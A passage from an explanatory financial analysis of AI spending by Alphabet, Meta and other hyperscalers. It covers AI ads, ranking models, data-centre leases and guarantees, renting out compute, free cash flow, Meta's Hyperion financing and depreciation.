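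Any company that runs a chatbot can try to sell ads in it. Google extended ads in AI Mode to ten more countries in October, and in the United States it is introducing ads that appear during longer conversations. AI Mode has less room for ads than a page of links. Schindler also said many of the questions come early in a purchase, when people are still working out what they want. An ad at that stage may shape the whole decision, but a shop will find it harder to trace the sale back to the ad, and so may pay less for it. If Google finds an ad format that works, its rivals can copy it.

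AI answers may be doing more harm to other people's websites. Google also places ads on partner sites and apps, and it showed 14% fewer of them in the third quarter than a year before. Rijo reports that the app side of this business grew while the website side shrank, as one would expect if people read AI answers instead of visiting the pages behind them. The damage to Alphabet is small because the price of these ads rose by 14% and the partner business makes up only about 6% of its revenue.

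### Whether AI Mode protects Search

In the example, Google earned 5 cents less on each of the eight searches that moved from ordinary search to AI Mode. If those eight people would otherwise have stayed with ordinary search, AI Mode lost Google 40 cents. If they would otherwise have gone to ChatGPT, Google would have lost the full 10 cents on each search, so AI Mode saved it 40 cents. Google's revenue is the same in both cases, so the October results can't show whether the protection is working.

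Google could find out by removing AI Mode for a random group of people and watching what they do. It may be trying something like this. On 30 October, one user posted that the AI Mode button had disappeared from his browser, but Rijo notes that a journalist could not reproduce this and that Google has not explained it.

Search has not collapsed, and its third-quarter revenue was about $6.8 billion higher than a year earlier. The break-even calculation for the hedge assumed that AI could destroy half of the core business, and nothing in Google's results so far is on that scale. Google seems instead to be keeping its users but earning less from some of what they do. The large threat is still a forecast, but this doesn't refute the hedge view, because a hedge is supposed to pay off in a future that hasn't arrived.

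It is also not obvious that protecting Search takes $51.4 billion of capex a quarter. Google needs enough servers to answer the questions people ask, and the cost of each answer is falling. It needs far more servers if it must also have the world's best model to stop people leaving. It may need the best model, since people can switch assistants in seconds, but this is the part of the argument that requires the most spending and has the least evidence.

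### A different danger for Meta

Meta sells advertisers its users' attention by showing ads between posts and videos. A chatbot can hurt that business by taking time people would have spent scrolling, or by doing their shopping so that they have no use for ads.

There is little sign that AI is drawing people away from Meta's apps. On the company's July call, Susan Li said that time spent on Instagram had grown by a double-digit percentage in a year and time spent on Facebook video by 9%. About 3.6 billion people use at least one Meta app every day.

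Revenue is doing even better. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta's advertising revenue rose by 26%, as it showed 10% more ads and the average price per ad rose by 14%. The increase was about $13 billion, nearly twice Google Search's gain. Some advertisers may simply be moving money from search to social media, which would hurt Google even without competition from chatbots.

The second danger comes partly from Meta itself, since Muse is a shopping agent. Meta has named commerce fees and subscriptions as ways to earn money from Muse but has given no revenue figure. Advertising would be hard to replace. At a 5% fee, Meta would earn $10 on a $200 purchase and would need about 25 billion such purchases a year to match its current ad revenue, or about seven for each daily user. Most of those users live in countries where $200 is a lot of money.

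### How a better ranking model raises revenue

When somebody opens Instagram, Meta has a fraction of a second to choose from an enormous number of ads. One system narrows them to a shortlist. A ranking model then estimates how likely the person is to click on each ad or buy the product. Roughly speaking, Meta multiplies that chance by the advertiser's bid and shows the ad with the highest result.

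If a shoe shop will pay $20 for a sale and Meta's model estimates a 1% chance that a user will buy, the ad space is worth 20 cents to Meta. A better model, which also uses data on the marathon videos she watched last week, finds another shop that will pay $20 but has a 1.3% chance of a sale, so the space is now worth 26 cents. Meta's average price per ad has risen by 30%, but neither shop pays more for a customer. A rise in ad prices can therefore be good for advertisers.

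Larger models can use more of Meta's data. Meta now runs every public post in Instagram's feed and Reels (short videos) through a large language model that identifies its topic and tone. It has also begun to use such models to predict the best ad for each person directly, whereas the older system scored each ad separately.

Meta has published several results:

| Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|
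| New ranking system for Reels, the largest single improvement so far | 0.15% more visits to Instagram |
| Language models that estimate people's preferences (early pilots) | 1% more actions in advertisers' apps, from Instagram ads |
| Better models of users, combined with Meta's main ad-ranking model | 8.3% more ad clicks and 15.7% more conversions on Facebook |
| Recommendations from an AI assistant for advertisers | nearly 5% more conversions at the same cost, and 9% more ad spending |

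The first three figures come from Meta's July call and the last from EconoTimes. In a controlled test, a company gives the new model to a random half of its users and keeps the old one for the rest, so the model is the only systematic difference between the two groups. Meta can easily run such tests and probably did here, but Li didn't say how many people took part, how long the tests lasted or what the new models were compared with. The last figure is weaker evidence because it compares businesses that used the assistant with similar ones that didn't, and a business that takes advice may have been about to spend more anyway.

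Even a good test can overstate Meta's gain from a better model, because advertisers have limited budgets. If the model uses up more of a shop's budget on the half of users who get it, less is left for the other half. The gap between the halves is then larger than the gain Meta would see if everyone had the new model.

The results are roughly consistent with the rise in Meta's ad prices. If advertisers paid the same for each conversion, 15.7% more conversions would raise the price of a Facebook ad by a similar percentage, and the average price across Meta's apps rose by 12% that quarter. Li attributed the rise to better ad performance, but also to a stronger economy and favourable exchange rates.

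### How much of the compute serves advertising

Zuckerberg told investors in July that a "substantial amount" of Meta's compute goes towards training models "to be a leading lab". The rest goes to advertising, the apps, new consumer products and services for businesses. He gave no percentages, though the case that Meta's spending is a hedge depends heavily on them.

If Meta's purchases have the same mix and lifetimes as Marlow's data centre, and investors want a 10% return, $140 billion of capex has to bring in about $34 billion in its first full year, before running costs. Meta's advertising revenue is running at about $252 billion a year. If all the capex served advertising, it would have to raise that revenue by about 13%, and the next year's purchases would have to produce a similar gain again. If only a third served advertising, the gain needed from that third would be 4% to 5%. The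 published results make a gain of 4% to 5% believable, but a 13% gain would require AI alone to supply about half of Meta's present yearly growth.

The two uses overlap, because models from the research lab can be used in the advertising system. Meta has started to use its Muse models to sort and summarise videos. But Li also said that Meta's huge audience should let it put its capacity to good use "regardless of whether our models are on the frontier". If so, Meta could protect its advertising without training the most advanced models, and would need another reason to spend money on them.

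### Growth after spending, and growth because of it

Meta is spending much more than it did in the third quarter of 2025, but its revenue is growing at the same rate. Revenue grew by 26% in that quarter, when capex was $19.4 billion. When Zuckerberg said in October that "our investments are paying off," as Gerut reports, revenue had also risen by 26%, but capex was a record $34.9 billion.

That comparison isn't quite fair to Meta, because the same percentage growth gets harder to sustain as a company gets larger, and the newest servers have barely come into use. But that delay also weakens Zuckerberg's claim. Servers that Meta bought in September 2026 did little for its revenue that month. If AI did cause the growth, it was mostly because of the smaller spending of earlier years, and nobody yet knows whether the larger sums will work as well.

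Meta's advertising growth may also have causes other than AI. The company has finished introducing ads on Threads, its text-based network, and is adding them to WhatsApp, which would have increased the number of ads even without a better AI model. Advertising growth may also have led to the AI spending, since it gives a company more money for data centres. Meta did not say how much of its third-quarter growth came from AI.

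### Apple, which mostly didn't build

The best evidence would come from a company that faced the same threat and didn't spend, and Apple is the usual candidate. Its annual accounts show capex of $12.7 billion in the year to September 2025, about what Meta now spends in five weeks. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next AI models would be based on Gemini. Bloomberg had reported a few months earlier that Apple expected to pay Google about $1 billion a year for its technology.

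Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, used a language model to score how deeply large American companies had adopted AI, from one to five, based on their annual reports. The "Magnificent Seven" are a group of very large technology companies that includes Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, and since 2023 all of them except Apple have had the top score. Across all the companies studied, heavier use of AI had no significant link with capex. Yu and colleagues don't claim to have found causes, and their scores depend on what companies choose to write about themselves, but the result makes sense because most companies that use AI rent it.

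Apple has so far remained one of the most profitable companies in the world despite holding back on AI spending. Its case is a poor test of the danger to Google and Meta, however, because Apple earns most of its money from selling devices. People need a device to use ChatGPT, and a better chatbot may give them a reason to buy a newer one. Apple is exposed to the decline of search mainly through Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Apple's browser. Those payments were $20 billion in 2022, according to evidence in the US government's antitrust case against Google.

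Licensing also works better for Apple than it would for the others. Apple can choose among several AI companies that want to reach its customers, but only because those companies have paid for data centres. If Google licensed its main model from OpenAI, it would depend on the company most likely to take its users.

Meta is somewhere in between. It could rent a general model for its assistant, as Apple does, and keep its own servers for ranking ads, which nobody else can do with Meta's data. That would protect its advertising business for much less money. Zuckerberg objects that Meta would then depend on another company's technology, as it has for years on Apple's phones, and he would rather own whatever people use next. Meta already sells glasses with its AI built in. If people came to prefer them to phones, Apple's core business would be threatened too, and its record so far would be little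 guide to whether it could still safely rent.

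## Whether the companies could stop, and what else the capacity could do

Apple can stop using Google's AI models when its agreement with Google ends. A company that builds its own data centres has many more commitments to get out of, some lasting decades. Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, according to Rijo. It had also signed $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases that had not yet begun, and had guaranteed up to $98.5 billion of other companies' obligations for data centres and power equipment. The purchases and leases make up nearly all of the $1.08 trillion of commitments in its accounts, so most of the guarantees must be additional to that total.

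Alphabet's purchase commitments rose by nearly $500 billion in three months, to $811.0 billion at the end of June, according to The Next Web's *Alphabet locked in $811 billion of future spending on AI infrastructure* (2026), which calls them "a bet, locked in by contract". Suppliers of scarce parts favour customers who promise to buy for years ahead, so companies tend to sign their longest contracts when demand is strongest. They would regret those contracts most if demand fell.

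### What falls due when

Alphabet's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) classes $200.7 billion of the company's June purchase commitments as short-term, which normally means payable within a year. Alphabet's capex over the same twelve months would be about $270 billion if it meets its 2026 plan and then spends at a rate of $300 billion a year. So even if every short-term commitment were for capex, about a quarter of the year's capex was not yet committed. The uncommitted share is probably larger, because some of the commitments are for electricity, video rights and hardware that Alphabet will sell to customers.

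That left $610.3 billion for later years. Alphabet doesn't publish a yearly breakdown, but spread evenly from July 2027 to the end of 2031, the total would come to about $136 billion a year. Alphabet could cut a $300 billion annual programme to that level, a reduction of more than half, and still spend more each year than the roughly $91 billion it invested in 2025.

When a contract lets the quantity or price vary, Alphabet counts only the minimum it has to buy. The total is therefore closer to the minimum it will spend than to the amount it plans to spend.

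### From unplaced orders to guarantees

A company can most easily cut spending on servers it hasn't ordered yet. It would lose some planning work and perhaps its place in the queue. Servers are most of the cost, so a company that can delay them keeps most of its freedom to cut back.

Meta is leaving its server decisions open for 2028 and beyond. Susan Li told investors in July 2026 that the company was building data centres and networks now "to accommodate future server decisions", which would let it match its investment to the pace of AI adoption. If Meta's costs divide as Alphabet's do, for every $100 billion of eventual capacity it must first spend about $40 billion on buildings and networks, and it can delay deciding on the other $60 billion. Keeping that option open is expensive, because empty buildings earn nothing.

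The flexibility doesn't apply now. Li said Meta currently aimed to get as much capacity as possible in 2026 and 2027, because she thought near-term capacity was worth more.

Signed purchases are harder to stop. Suppose Marlow has ordered $30 million of servers and then wants to cancel. If other buyers are waiting, the supplier may release Marlow for a small fee and sell the servers to them. If nobody else wants the servers, the supplier has good reason to hold Marlow to the contract. Alphabet is a far more important customer and could probably negotiate delays, but it too would most want to cancel when few others wanted the servers, and its bargaining position would be weakest then.

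Leases can last much longer than the machines inside the building. By June, Alphabet had signed data-centre leases that were due to start between 2026 and 2031 and can't be cancelled for between one and 26 years. A 15-year lease spans three generations of servers that last five years each. If Marlow leases a hall for 15 years at $1 million a year, stops needing it after five and can sublet it for only $600,000 a year, it loses $400,000 a year for the remaining ten, or $4 million in total.

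Short leases avoid this problem but usually cost more. In June Alphabet signed one for about $5.8 billion, starting in the third quarter. It was using outside capacity temporarily while its own supply was short, according to StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

Companies can stop a data-centre project at several points because they build in phases. Alphabet buys the land, puts up the buildings and only then installs servers, and a project can take years. If it stops after buying the land, it can sell the site, perhaps at a profit if there is a grid connection. Once the buildings are up, it owns a specialised property that only a few other companies could use.

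Power contracts can bind a company even if it never opens the data centre. Many are take-or-pay, so the buyer pays for a minimum amount of electricity even if it uses less. Alphabet includes these contracts in its purchase commitments but leaves out power agreements with no fixed minimum. Amazon's contract with Talen Energy, signed in 2025, runs to 2042 and covers up to 1,920 megawatts from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Talen expected about $18 billion from it. A buyer with too much electricity can often resell it, so it may lose only the difference between the contract price and the market price.

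Guarantees are the hardest to control, because another company's failure triggers the payment. In 2025, Google agreed that if Fluidstack, a young cloud company, didn't pay what it owed TeraWulf, the owner of its data centres, Google would cover up to $3.2 billion. Such a promise costs little while AI is growing, and it helps new data centres get built. But if demand collapses and the tenants fail, Google owes the rent it guaranteed at a time when its own servers may be idle.

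Alphabet has some protection. If a tenant defaults, it can take over the lease for its own use or sublet the space, and it can end some guarantees early by making a payment. Both rights are worth most when only one tenant fails and the market is healthy. Alphabet should also expect to pay much less than the $98.5 billion, since it would owe that much only if nearly everyone it had guaranteed failed. But the sum is growing quickly. In June Alphabet had $51.4 billion of guarantees in force and had agreed to provide another $24.1 billion, subject to final terms.

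### Oracle's leases and Meta's short ones

Oracle would find it harder to cut back than Alphabet. In November 2025 it had committed $248 billion to leases that had not yet started, almost all for data centres and cloud capacity, with terms of 15 to 19 years. That is more than four times its revenue in the 2025 financial year. Alphabet's $130.5 billion is about the same as its revenue in a single quarter.

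The reported $300 billion order from OpenAI, Oracle's largest customer, covers about five years, so Oracle could be paying rent on the buildings for a decade or more after the contract ends. To cover that rent, it would need OpenAI to renew or other customers to take the space.

In June 2024, Microsoft had $117 billion of leases that had not yet started, a little less than half its annual revenue, with terms of up to 20 years. Its large software business could pay the rent if cloud demand fell short, which puts it much closer to Alphabet's position than to Oracle's.

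Meta has tried to keep some of its leases short. In October 2025 it formed a $27 billion venture with funds managed by Blue Owl, an investment firm, to develop its Hyperion campus in Louisiana. The venture owns the buildings, and Meta rents them for an initial four years with options to extend. But Meta guaranteed part of the campus's value for its first 16 years of operation, so if Meta leaves and the buildings are worth too little, it may have to pay the venture up to an agreed limit. This arrangement is easier to leave than a 16-year lease but much less flexible than an ordinary four-year one.

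Meta has also been contracting for other companies' capacity. Stan (2026), in *Meta signs new AI computing deals with data-centre firm Crusoe*, reported in June that Meta would take about 1.6 gigawatts at sites in Texas and Missouri, more than three times what Crux plans to offer in 2027.

### Moving servers to other work

A company that can't cancel its server orders may still be able to use the servers for something else. How easily it can do so depends on the chips, the connections between them and the software that runs on them.

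Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of chips that exchange results constantly, so they need very fast links and usually sit close together. Answering a user's question takes far fewer chips. A company can therefore divide a training cluster into small groups and use it to answer questions, although this wastes some of the expensive network. The reverse is harder, because chips installed in small groups near users lack the connections to train a large model together.

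Models that rank advertisements look up information about people and ads in enormous tables, so they need a lot of memory, and they have to finish before the page loads. Graphics processors, the general-purpose AI chips that Nvidia sells, can handle ad ranking, training and answering questions. Meta also designs its own chips, and it built the early versions mainly for ranking posts and ads. Li said in July that designing chips would give Meta flexibility and more leverage over suppliers. But the chips give Meta less flexibility to serve outside customers, who would have to adapt their software to a chip that nobody else uses.

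| Hardware | Training large models | Answering users | Ranking ads | Renting out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large clusters of Nvidia chips | well suited | works, but wastes some of the network | works | easiest, since most AI software already runs on them |
| Large clusters of Google's TPUs | well suited | well suited | works | needs customers willing to adapt their software |
| Small groups of chips near users | poorly suited | well suited | works | mainly to customers answering questions |
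| Meta's early ranking chips | poorly suited | limited | well suited | difficult |

Google's position is better than it might look from the table, because Anthropic and other large customers have already adapted their software to TPUs. Anthropic has also adapted its software to Amazon's Trainium chips. Each new customer makes the hardware easier to rent to the next, since more engineers know how to use it.

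Buildings also limit reuse. A cabinet of Nvidia's recent chips can draw about 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, while many older data centres allowed 10 or 15 kilowatts per cabinet and used air cooling. An older hall would need major rebuilding to hold the new machines. A hall designed for them can hold ordinary servers, but its owner will have overpaid for power and cooling.

So Pichai was broadly right in 2024 that Alphabet could use surplus equipment elsewhere in the company, but the other work may not be worth as much. A cluster built to train the world's best model can rank advertisements, but cheaper machines could probably do that too.

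### Meta as a seller of compute

Meta's other fallback is to rent servers to outsiders. *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a Bloomberg report of 1 July that the company was building a cloud business to sell excess capacity. Meta was considering letting customers use AI models running on its servers, as Amazon does with its Bedrock service, or renting out the raw computing power, as CoreWeave and other specialist AI clouds do. The plans were at an early stage and could still change.

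Zuckerberg confirmed the idea eight days later, saying that selling compute "makes sense". Shares in CoreWeave and two similar companies fell, although Meta was one of their biggest customers. Dina notes that cloud computing has lower margins than Meta is used to, and that Meta has never run a cloud business.

In mid-July, The New York Times reported that Anthropic was in early talks to lease compute from Meta for two years and pay in monthly instalments. The News International put the deal at more than $10 billion (*Meta, Anthropic seek $10 billion AI compute lease deal*, 2026), while the Milwaukee Sun put it at up to $10 billion (*Meta in talks to lease AI computing power to Anthropic*).

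If Anthropic leased $10 billion of compute from Meta over two years, it would pay about $417 million a month. That is a third of the $1.25 billion a month in its agreement with SpaceX, the comparison used in *Anthropic is in early talks to lease $10 billion in compute* (Constantin, 2026). Meta would receive $5 billion a year, less than 4% of its planned 2026 capex, so it would need many such customers before renting could support a large part of its spending.

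On the July call, JP Morgan analyst Doug Anmuth asked why Meta was considering selling compute while buying it from other companies. Zuckerberg answered that there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand". He said Meta had good uses for its own servers and was also getting offers above what it had paid. He thought it would be foolish to sell everything for a short-term profit, because Meta could earn higher margins by selling AI models and services that run on the servers.

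That makes sense as a way to run a business, but it doesn't show whether the fallback would work. The fallback is for a time when Meta has more servers than it can use, and Zuckerberg was describing a shortage.

So far, Meta has mostly bought compute rather than sold it. It doesn't appear to have announced a contract with Anthropic since the July reports. Its apps' non-advertising revenue grew only from about $1 billion in the second quarter to $1.1 billion in the third, so sales of compute can have added little. Meta has also been negotiating to rent more chips from Crux and Google Cloud.

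### When everyone has servers to spare

Renting out servers is a poor fallback if everyone else has to do the same at the same time. Suppose an AI chip, with its share of the server around it, costs $40,000 and runs for 8,000 hours a year for five years. The owner needs $1 an hour to recover the purchase price and another 50 cents for electricity, staff and other running costs. If the chip rents for $2.50 an hour, the owner makes a profit of $1 an hour.

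After two years, demand falls and several companies have idle chips. The purchase price is already spent, so each owner does better by accepting any rent above the running cost of 50 cents an hour than by switching the chip off. Competition could push the rent down to 60 cents. The owner still has $24,000 to recover over the next three years, but at 10 cents an hour above running costs it would recover only $2,400, losing 90% of the remaining investment even though the chip stays in use.

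Chip rents can drop sharply even without a slump. Eugene Cheah, who ran an AI start-up, wrote in October 2024 that the price of renting Nvidia's H100 chip had fallen from about $8 an hour in 2023 to about $2 in some places. Demand for AI grew, but the supply of chips grew faster.

The hyperscalers could make a slump worse because several of them are also large customers of other cloud providers. If Meta gave up on superintelligence, it might put its own servers on the market and let its contracts with Google Cloud and CoreWeave run out. That decision would both increase the supply of computing capacity and reduce demand for it. Google would then have to compete with Meta to find new customers.

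Supporters of the spending answer that the industry has too little capacity. Li told investors that companies had historically built too little for AI, and she expected capacity to stay tight for the foreseeable future. Alphabet is paying extra to rent from competitors, and other companies are offering Meta more for its compute than it paid. Cheaper computing should also attract customers who can't afford it now, which would put some limit on how far rents could fall.

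The shortage is good evidence that a company could find tenants for its spare servers in 2026, and probably in 2027. It is weaker evidence about 2029, because the shortage is causing companies to order several years of extra supply. Rents in 2029 will depend on how much of that supply arrives and how fast demand grows, and today's prices are not enough to predict either.

### Meta in 2022 and Microsoft in 2025

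Meta has cut back a large investment programme before. By November 2022 its shares had lost about three quarters of their value in little more than a year, as advertising revenue fell and investors lost patience with its spending on virtual reality. In October 2022 it had forecast capex of $34–39 billion for 2023. It spent $28.1 billion, 23% below the middle of that range and 12% less than in 2022. It also announced about 21,000 job cuts.

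Stopping half-built projects was fairly cheap for Meta. It cancelled several data centres to switch to a design better suited to AI, and in 2022 it wrote off $1.34 billion of data-centre assets, about 4% of that year's capex. The same percentage of its 2026 spending would be roughly $6 billion. But Meta now has more long-term contracts with outside suppliers, so stopping would probably cost a larger share of capex this time.

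Zuckerberg saved money on staff, offices and data centres but spent more on the project he cared about most, Reality Labs, the virtual reality division that had worried investors. Its losses rose from $13.7 billion in 2022 to $16.1 billion in 2023. The episode shows that Meta can cut its capex within a year when its shareholders are unhappy, but it gives less reason to think that Zuckerberg would cut superintelligence research first.

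Microsoft cut back some of its plans while demand for AI was still growing. In February 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled American data-centre leases totalling a couple of hundred megawatts. A month later they estimated that it had abandoned about two gigawatts of projects in the United States and Europe over six months, partly because it had decided not to support some of OpenAI's additional training. In April Microsoft also paused $1 billion of planned construction in Ohio.

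Microsoft slowed some projects, but its capex still rose from about $56 billion in the financial year to June 2024 to about $88 billion the following year. Many of the agreements it dropped were still at an early stage, and TD Cowen found that Google and Meta had taken over some of the capacity. Landlords are much more willing to let a tenant go when another is waiting, so Microsoft's experience is little guide to what would happen if all the hyperscalers tried to leave together.

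Five months after pausing the Ohio projects, Microsoft needed more capacity again. In September 2025 it agreed to pay Nebius, a specialist AI cloud company, $17.4 billion for computing capacity through 2031.

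## What the spending does to cash flow, borrowing and profit

A company can keep building through a bad year if its own cash covers the cost. Alphabet's cash did so until the spring of 2026, when capital spending exceeded operating cash flow. Gerut reports that Alphabet's free cash flow fell to minus $5.9 billion in the second quarter and minus $9.1 billion in the third. Meta's free cash flow turned negative in the third quarter, at minus $2.1 billion.

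| Company and period | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow | Debt raised | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, quarter to September 2026 | $42.3bn | $51.4bn | –$9.1bn | $28.7bn | sold $12.4bn |
| Alphabet, year to September 2026 | $179.5bn | $159.8bn | $19.7bn | at least $85bn | $84.8bn sale announced in June |
| Meta, quarter to September 2026 | $32.8bn | $34.9bn | –$2.1bn | probably little or none | probably none |
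| Meta, year to September 2026 | $133.1bn | $108.0bn | $25.1bn | about $55bn | probably none |
| Microsoft, quarter to December 2025 | $35.8bn | $29.9bn | $5.9bn | no large sale | bought back |
| Microsoft, year to December 2025 | $160.5bn | $83.1bn | $77.4bn | no large sale | bought back |
| Amazon, year to December 2025 | $139.5bn | $128.3bn | $11.2bn | about $15bn | none |
| Oracle, quarter to November 2025 | $2.1bn | $12.0bn | –$10.0bn | about $18bn | little change |
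| Oracle, year to November 2025 | $22.3bn | $35.5bn | –$13.2bn | at least $18bn | little change |

The Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle rows end in late 2025, before the steepest increases in spending. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion on capex in 2026, 58% more than its 2025 operating cash flow. That cash flow had grown by 20% in a year, and if it grew by another 20%, it would still be more than $50 billion below the planned capex. The headline of 鲍's report on Amazon's October earnings call describes the company's cash flow as "burnt through".

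Microsoft's operating cash flow probably still covers its capex. It spent $39.4 billion in cash on capex in the third quarter of 2026, and its operating cash flow in the same quarter of 2025 was $45.1 billion. If operating cash flow was the same a year later, Microsoft had nearly $6 billion left after capex.

Oracle had already run a full-year cash deficit, spending $1.59 on capex for every dollar of operating cash flow. In February 2026 it said it would raise $45–50 billion during the year, about half of it from shares and similar securities.

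### Alphabet's third quarter, line by line

Alphabet's profit and cash flow differed by about $35 billion in one quarter. The figures below, mostly from Rijo, account for the difference.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Net income | $26.5bn |
| Add depreciation | $8.4bn |
| Add pay in the form of shares | $8.6bn |
| Add losses on shares in other companies | $9.0bn |
| Add other items that used no cash (the remainder) | $7.2bn |
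| Subtract the increase in working capital | –$17.4bn |
| **Operating cash flow** | **$42.3bn** |
| Subtract capex | –$51.4bn |
| **Free cash flow** | **–$9.1bn** |

Working capital is the money tied up in day-to-day business, such as unsold goods and bills customers haven't paid, minus the bills the company itself hasn't paid. In this quarter, the amount customers owed Alphabet rose by $3.9 billion. Inventory used another $3.2 billion of cash, tax payments used $3.7 billion and a group of other assets used $7.8 billion. Customers who paid in advance added $2.6 billion.

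Working capital had added $3.8 billion to Alphabet's cash a year earlier, and its contribution then fell by $21.2 billion. Capex rose by $27.4 billion over the same period, while the rest of the business brought in about $15.1 billion more cash. As a result, free cash flow fell from $24.5 billion to minus $9.1 billion.

Capex alone would not have pushed Alphabet's free cash flow into deficit. If working capital had stayed level, free cash flow would have been about $8.4 billion. If capex had instead stayed at its year-earlier level, free cash flow would have been $18.3 billion, even with the drain from working capital.

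The drain from working capital is likely to be the shorter-lived of the two causes, because customers usually pay their bills and Alphabet gets its money back from inventory when it sells the goods. Rijo notes that the same quarterly filing records a $5.2 billion payment of a European fine, which is unrelated to data centres. But working capital is partly tied to AI. Inventory, much of it AI chips for sale, had grown to $13.3 billion by the end of September. Alphabet counts those chips as inventory and identical chips for its own data centres as capex.

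The $28.7 billion of notes, a form of bond, and $12.4 billion of new shares came to $41.1 billion, more than four times the quarter's deficit. Over the first nine months of 2026 the deficit was only $4.8 billion. Yet in June Alphabet had announced a share sale of $84.8 billion, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway, an American investment company. The shares it sold in the third quarter may be part of that sale. It had also sold about $25 billion of bonds in November 2025 and about $32 billion in February 2026.

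Alphabet was evidently raising money for future spending. Its capex plan implies $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter. If operating cash flow that quarter is about $52 billion, as it was in the last quarter of 2025, Alphabet would have a free cash flow deficit of $11–21 billion. That excludes what it spends on shares in private companies.

### Meta's smaller deficit

Meta's free cash flow fell by $12.7 billion in a year, from the $10.6 billion that Meta (2025) reported for the third quarter of 2025. Capex explains all of the decline, because it rose by $15.5 billion while operating cash flow rose by $2.8 billion.

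Meta's operating profit fell by 37% over the same period, mainly because of a $9.9 billion charge for a legal settlement with state attorneys general. Gerut reports that Meta will pay the states over about a decade, so most of the cash will go out after the charge reduced profit.

Meta doesn't appear to have borrowed much in the third quarter. Its cash and securities fell from $90.3 billion to $82.4 billion, according to 金融界's *Meta(META.US)Q3营收同比增长26%至646亿美元 近百亿诉讼费用拖累营业利润下滑37%* (2026). If its dividend and the taxes it pays when staff receive shares stayed at their second-quarter levels, they and the negative free cash flow would account for almost exactly that fall. But Meta had raised $24.9 billion of long-term debt in the second quarter (Meta, 2026) and sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025.

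Meta also has more money for data centres because it stopped buying back its own shares. It spent $26.3 billion on buybacks in 2025, all in the first three quarters, according to its annual results, and nothing in the first half of 2026. Buybacks had offset the new shares Meta gives its staff. Pay in shares was worth $7.7 billion in the second quarter. This pay uses no cash, so it doesn't reduce operating cash flow, but it leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company.

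Lower taxes have also helped cash flow. Since 2025, American law has let companies deduct the full cost of qualifying equipment from taxable profit as soon as they start using it, instead of over several years. Meta paid $2.0 billion in cash income taxes in the first half of 2026, about 5% of its pre-tax profit, compared with $5.5 billion a year earlier. Heavy capex probably explains much of the drop. If so, some of the operating cash that pays for Meta's data centres comes from the tax savings on building them, and its tax bill will rise when construction slows.

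Meta is adding more assets than even its capex figure shows. In the first half of 2026, its property and equipment grew by $49.3 billion after roughly $12 billion of depreciation, so it must have added about $61 billion of assets. It paid $49.1 billion in cash for property and equipment over the same period. Leases probably explain some of the difference, and unpaid bills much of the rest, since the amount Meta owed suppliers rose by $7 billion.

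The fourth quarter is likely to be much worse. Meta spent $85.8 billion in the first nine months, so its plan of $135–145 billion for the year leaves $49–59 billion for the last three. Operating cash flow was $36.2 billion in the final quarter of 2025. If it grows by 25%, to about $45 billion, it will still fall $4–14 billion short of the planned spending.

### Hyperion, and debt that belongs to somebody else

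Meta's accounts show $83.7 billion of long-term debt at the end of June 2026, excluding the money borrowed to build its Hyperion campus.

Meta owns 20% of the joint venture developing the campus, and Blue Owl's funds own 80%. Morgan Stanley arranged more than $27 billion of debt and about $2.5 billion of equity for a separate company set up for the project, according to invest24, a site of investment notes. That company owes the debt, which Meta's rent will ultimately repay.

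Accounting rules would require Meta to put the venture's debts on its own balance sheet if it controlled the venture. Control roughly means making the decisions that most affect the venture's results while bearing a large part of its gains or losses. Meta treats Hyperion as something it partly owns and rents but doesn't control. If Meta had borrowed the $27 billion itself, its long-term debt would have been about a third higher.

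The arrangement also changes when Meta's free cash flow falls. Suppose the rent is $2.7 billion a year, a tenth of the construction cost. Because the venture builds the data centre, Meta avoids $27 billion of capex during construction, but the rent reduces its operating cash flow, and therefore its free cash flow, by $2.7 billion every year afterwards.

When the lease starts, Meta will have to record a liability for the rent it has committed to pay. The initial term is four years, so on these figures and at 6% interest the liability would be about $9 billion. The bondholders are counting on the campus being used for much longer, so they wanted Meta to guarantee part of its value. The guarantee would add to the liability only the amount Meta expected to pay under it.

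Meta pays extra to be able to leave the venture after four years, subject to the guarantee, and to report less debt. According to Invest24's notes, the debt has a credit rating of A+, slightly below Meta's own AA–, and an interest rate 2.25 percentage points above that of American government bonds. If Meta could have borrowed in its own name at a rate one percentage point lower, the venture would cost it an extra $270 million a year.

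Hyperion is a small part of what Meta's balance sheet leaves out. By March 2026 Meta had signed $182.9 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to its *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026). That is about three times its long-term debt at the time. The comparison slightly overstates the difference, because the lease figure adds up payments over as long as 30 years and some of them cover what would otherwise be interest. Even so, most of what Meta has promised to pay for data centres is not in its bonds.

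Meta also has to set aside cash as security. One purchase agreement required it to hold $5 billion in reserve until it had made the purchases. Its restricted cash, which it can't spend freely, rose from $3.2 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.8 billion by June.

### Why profit falls later than cash

Alphabet's capex in the third quarter was six times its depreciation, so most of the cost had yet to reach the profit figures.

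Part of the delay comes from spreading the cost over an asset's life, as Marlow did. Depreciation also doesn't begin until the asset is ready for use, so a half-built data centre uses a lot of cash but barely reduces profit. During construction, even the interest on money borrowed to build it usually counts as part of its cost.

Alphabet plans about $200 billion of capex for 2026. If 60% of $200 billion goes on servers that last six years, their depreciation is $20 billion a year. If the other $80 billion lasts 20 years on average, that adds $4 billion, for a total of $24 billion. If the servers last only three years, their depreciation doubles to $40 billion and the total is $44 billion. The cash spent is the same in both cases, but profit before tax differs by $20 billion a year.

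The charges build up if the company spends $200 billion every year:

| Year | Depreciation if servers last six years | Depreciation if servers last three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $24bn | $44bn |
| 2 | $48bn | $88bn |
| 3 | $72bn | $132bn |
| 4 | $96bn | $136bn |
| 5 | $120bn | $140bn |
| 6 | $144bn | $144bn |

By the sixth year, the assumption about how long servers last makes no difference to the yearly charge. Over the whole period, though, the company that assumes six years reports $180 billion more profit before tax and has that much more in assets on its books. If spending keeps growing, the gap between the yearly charges never closes.

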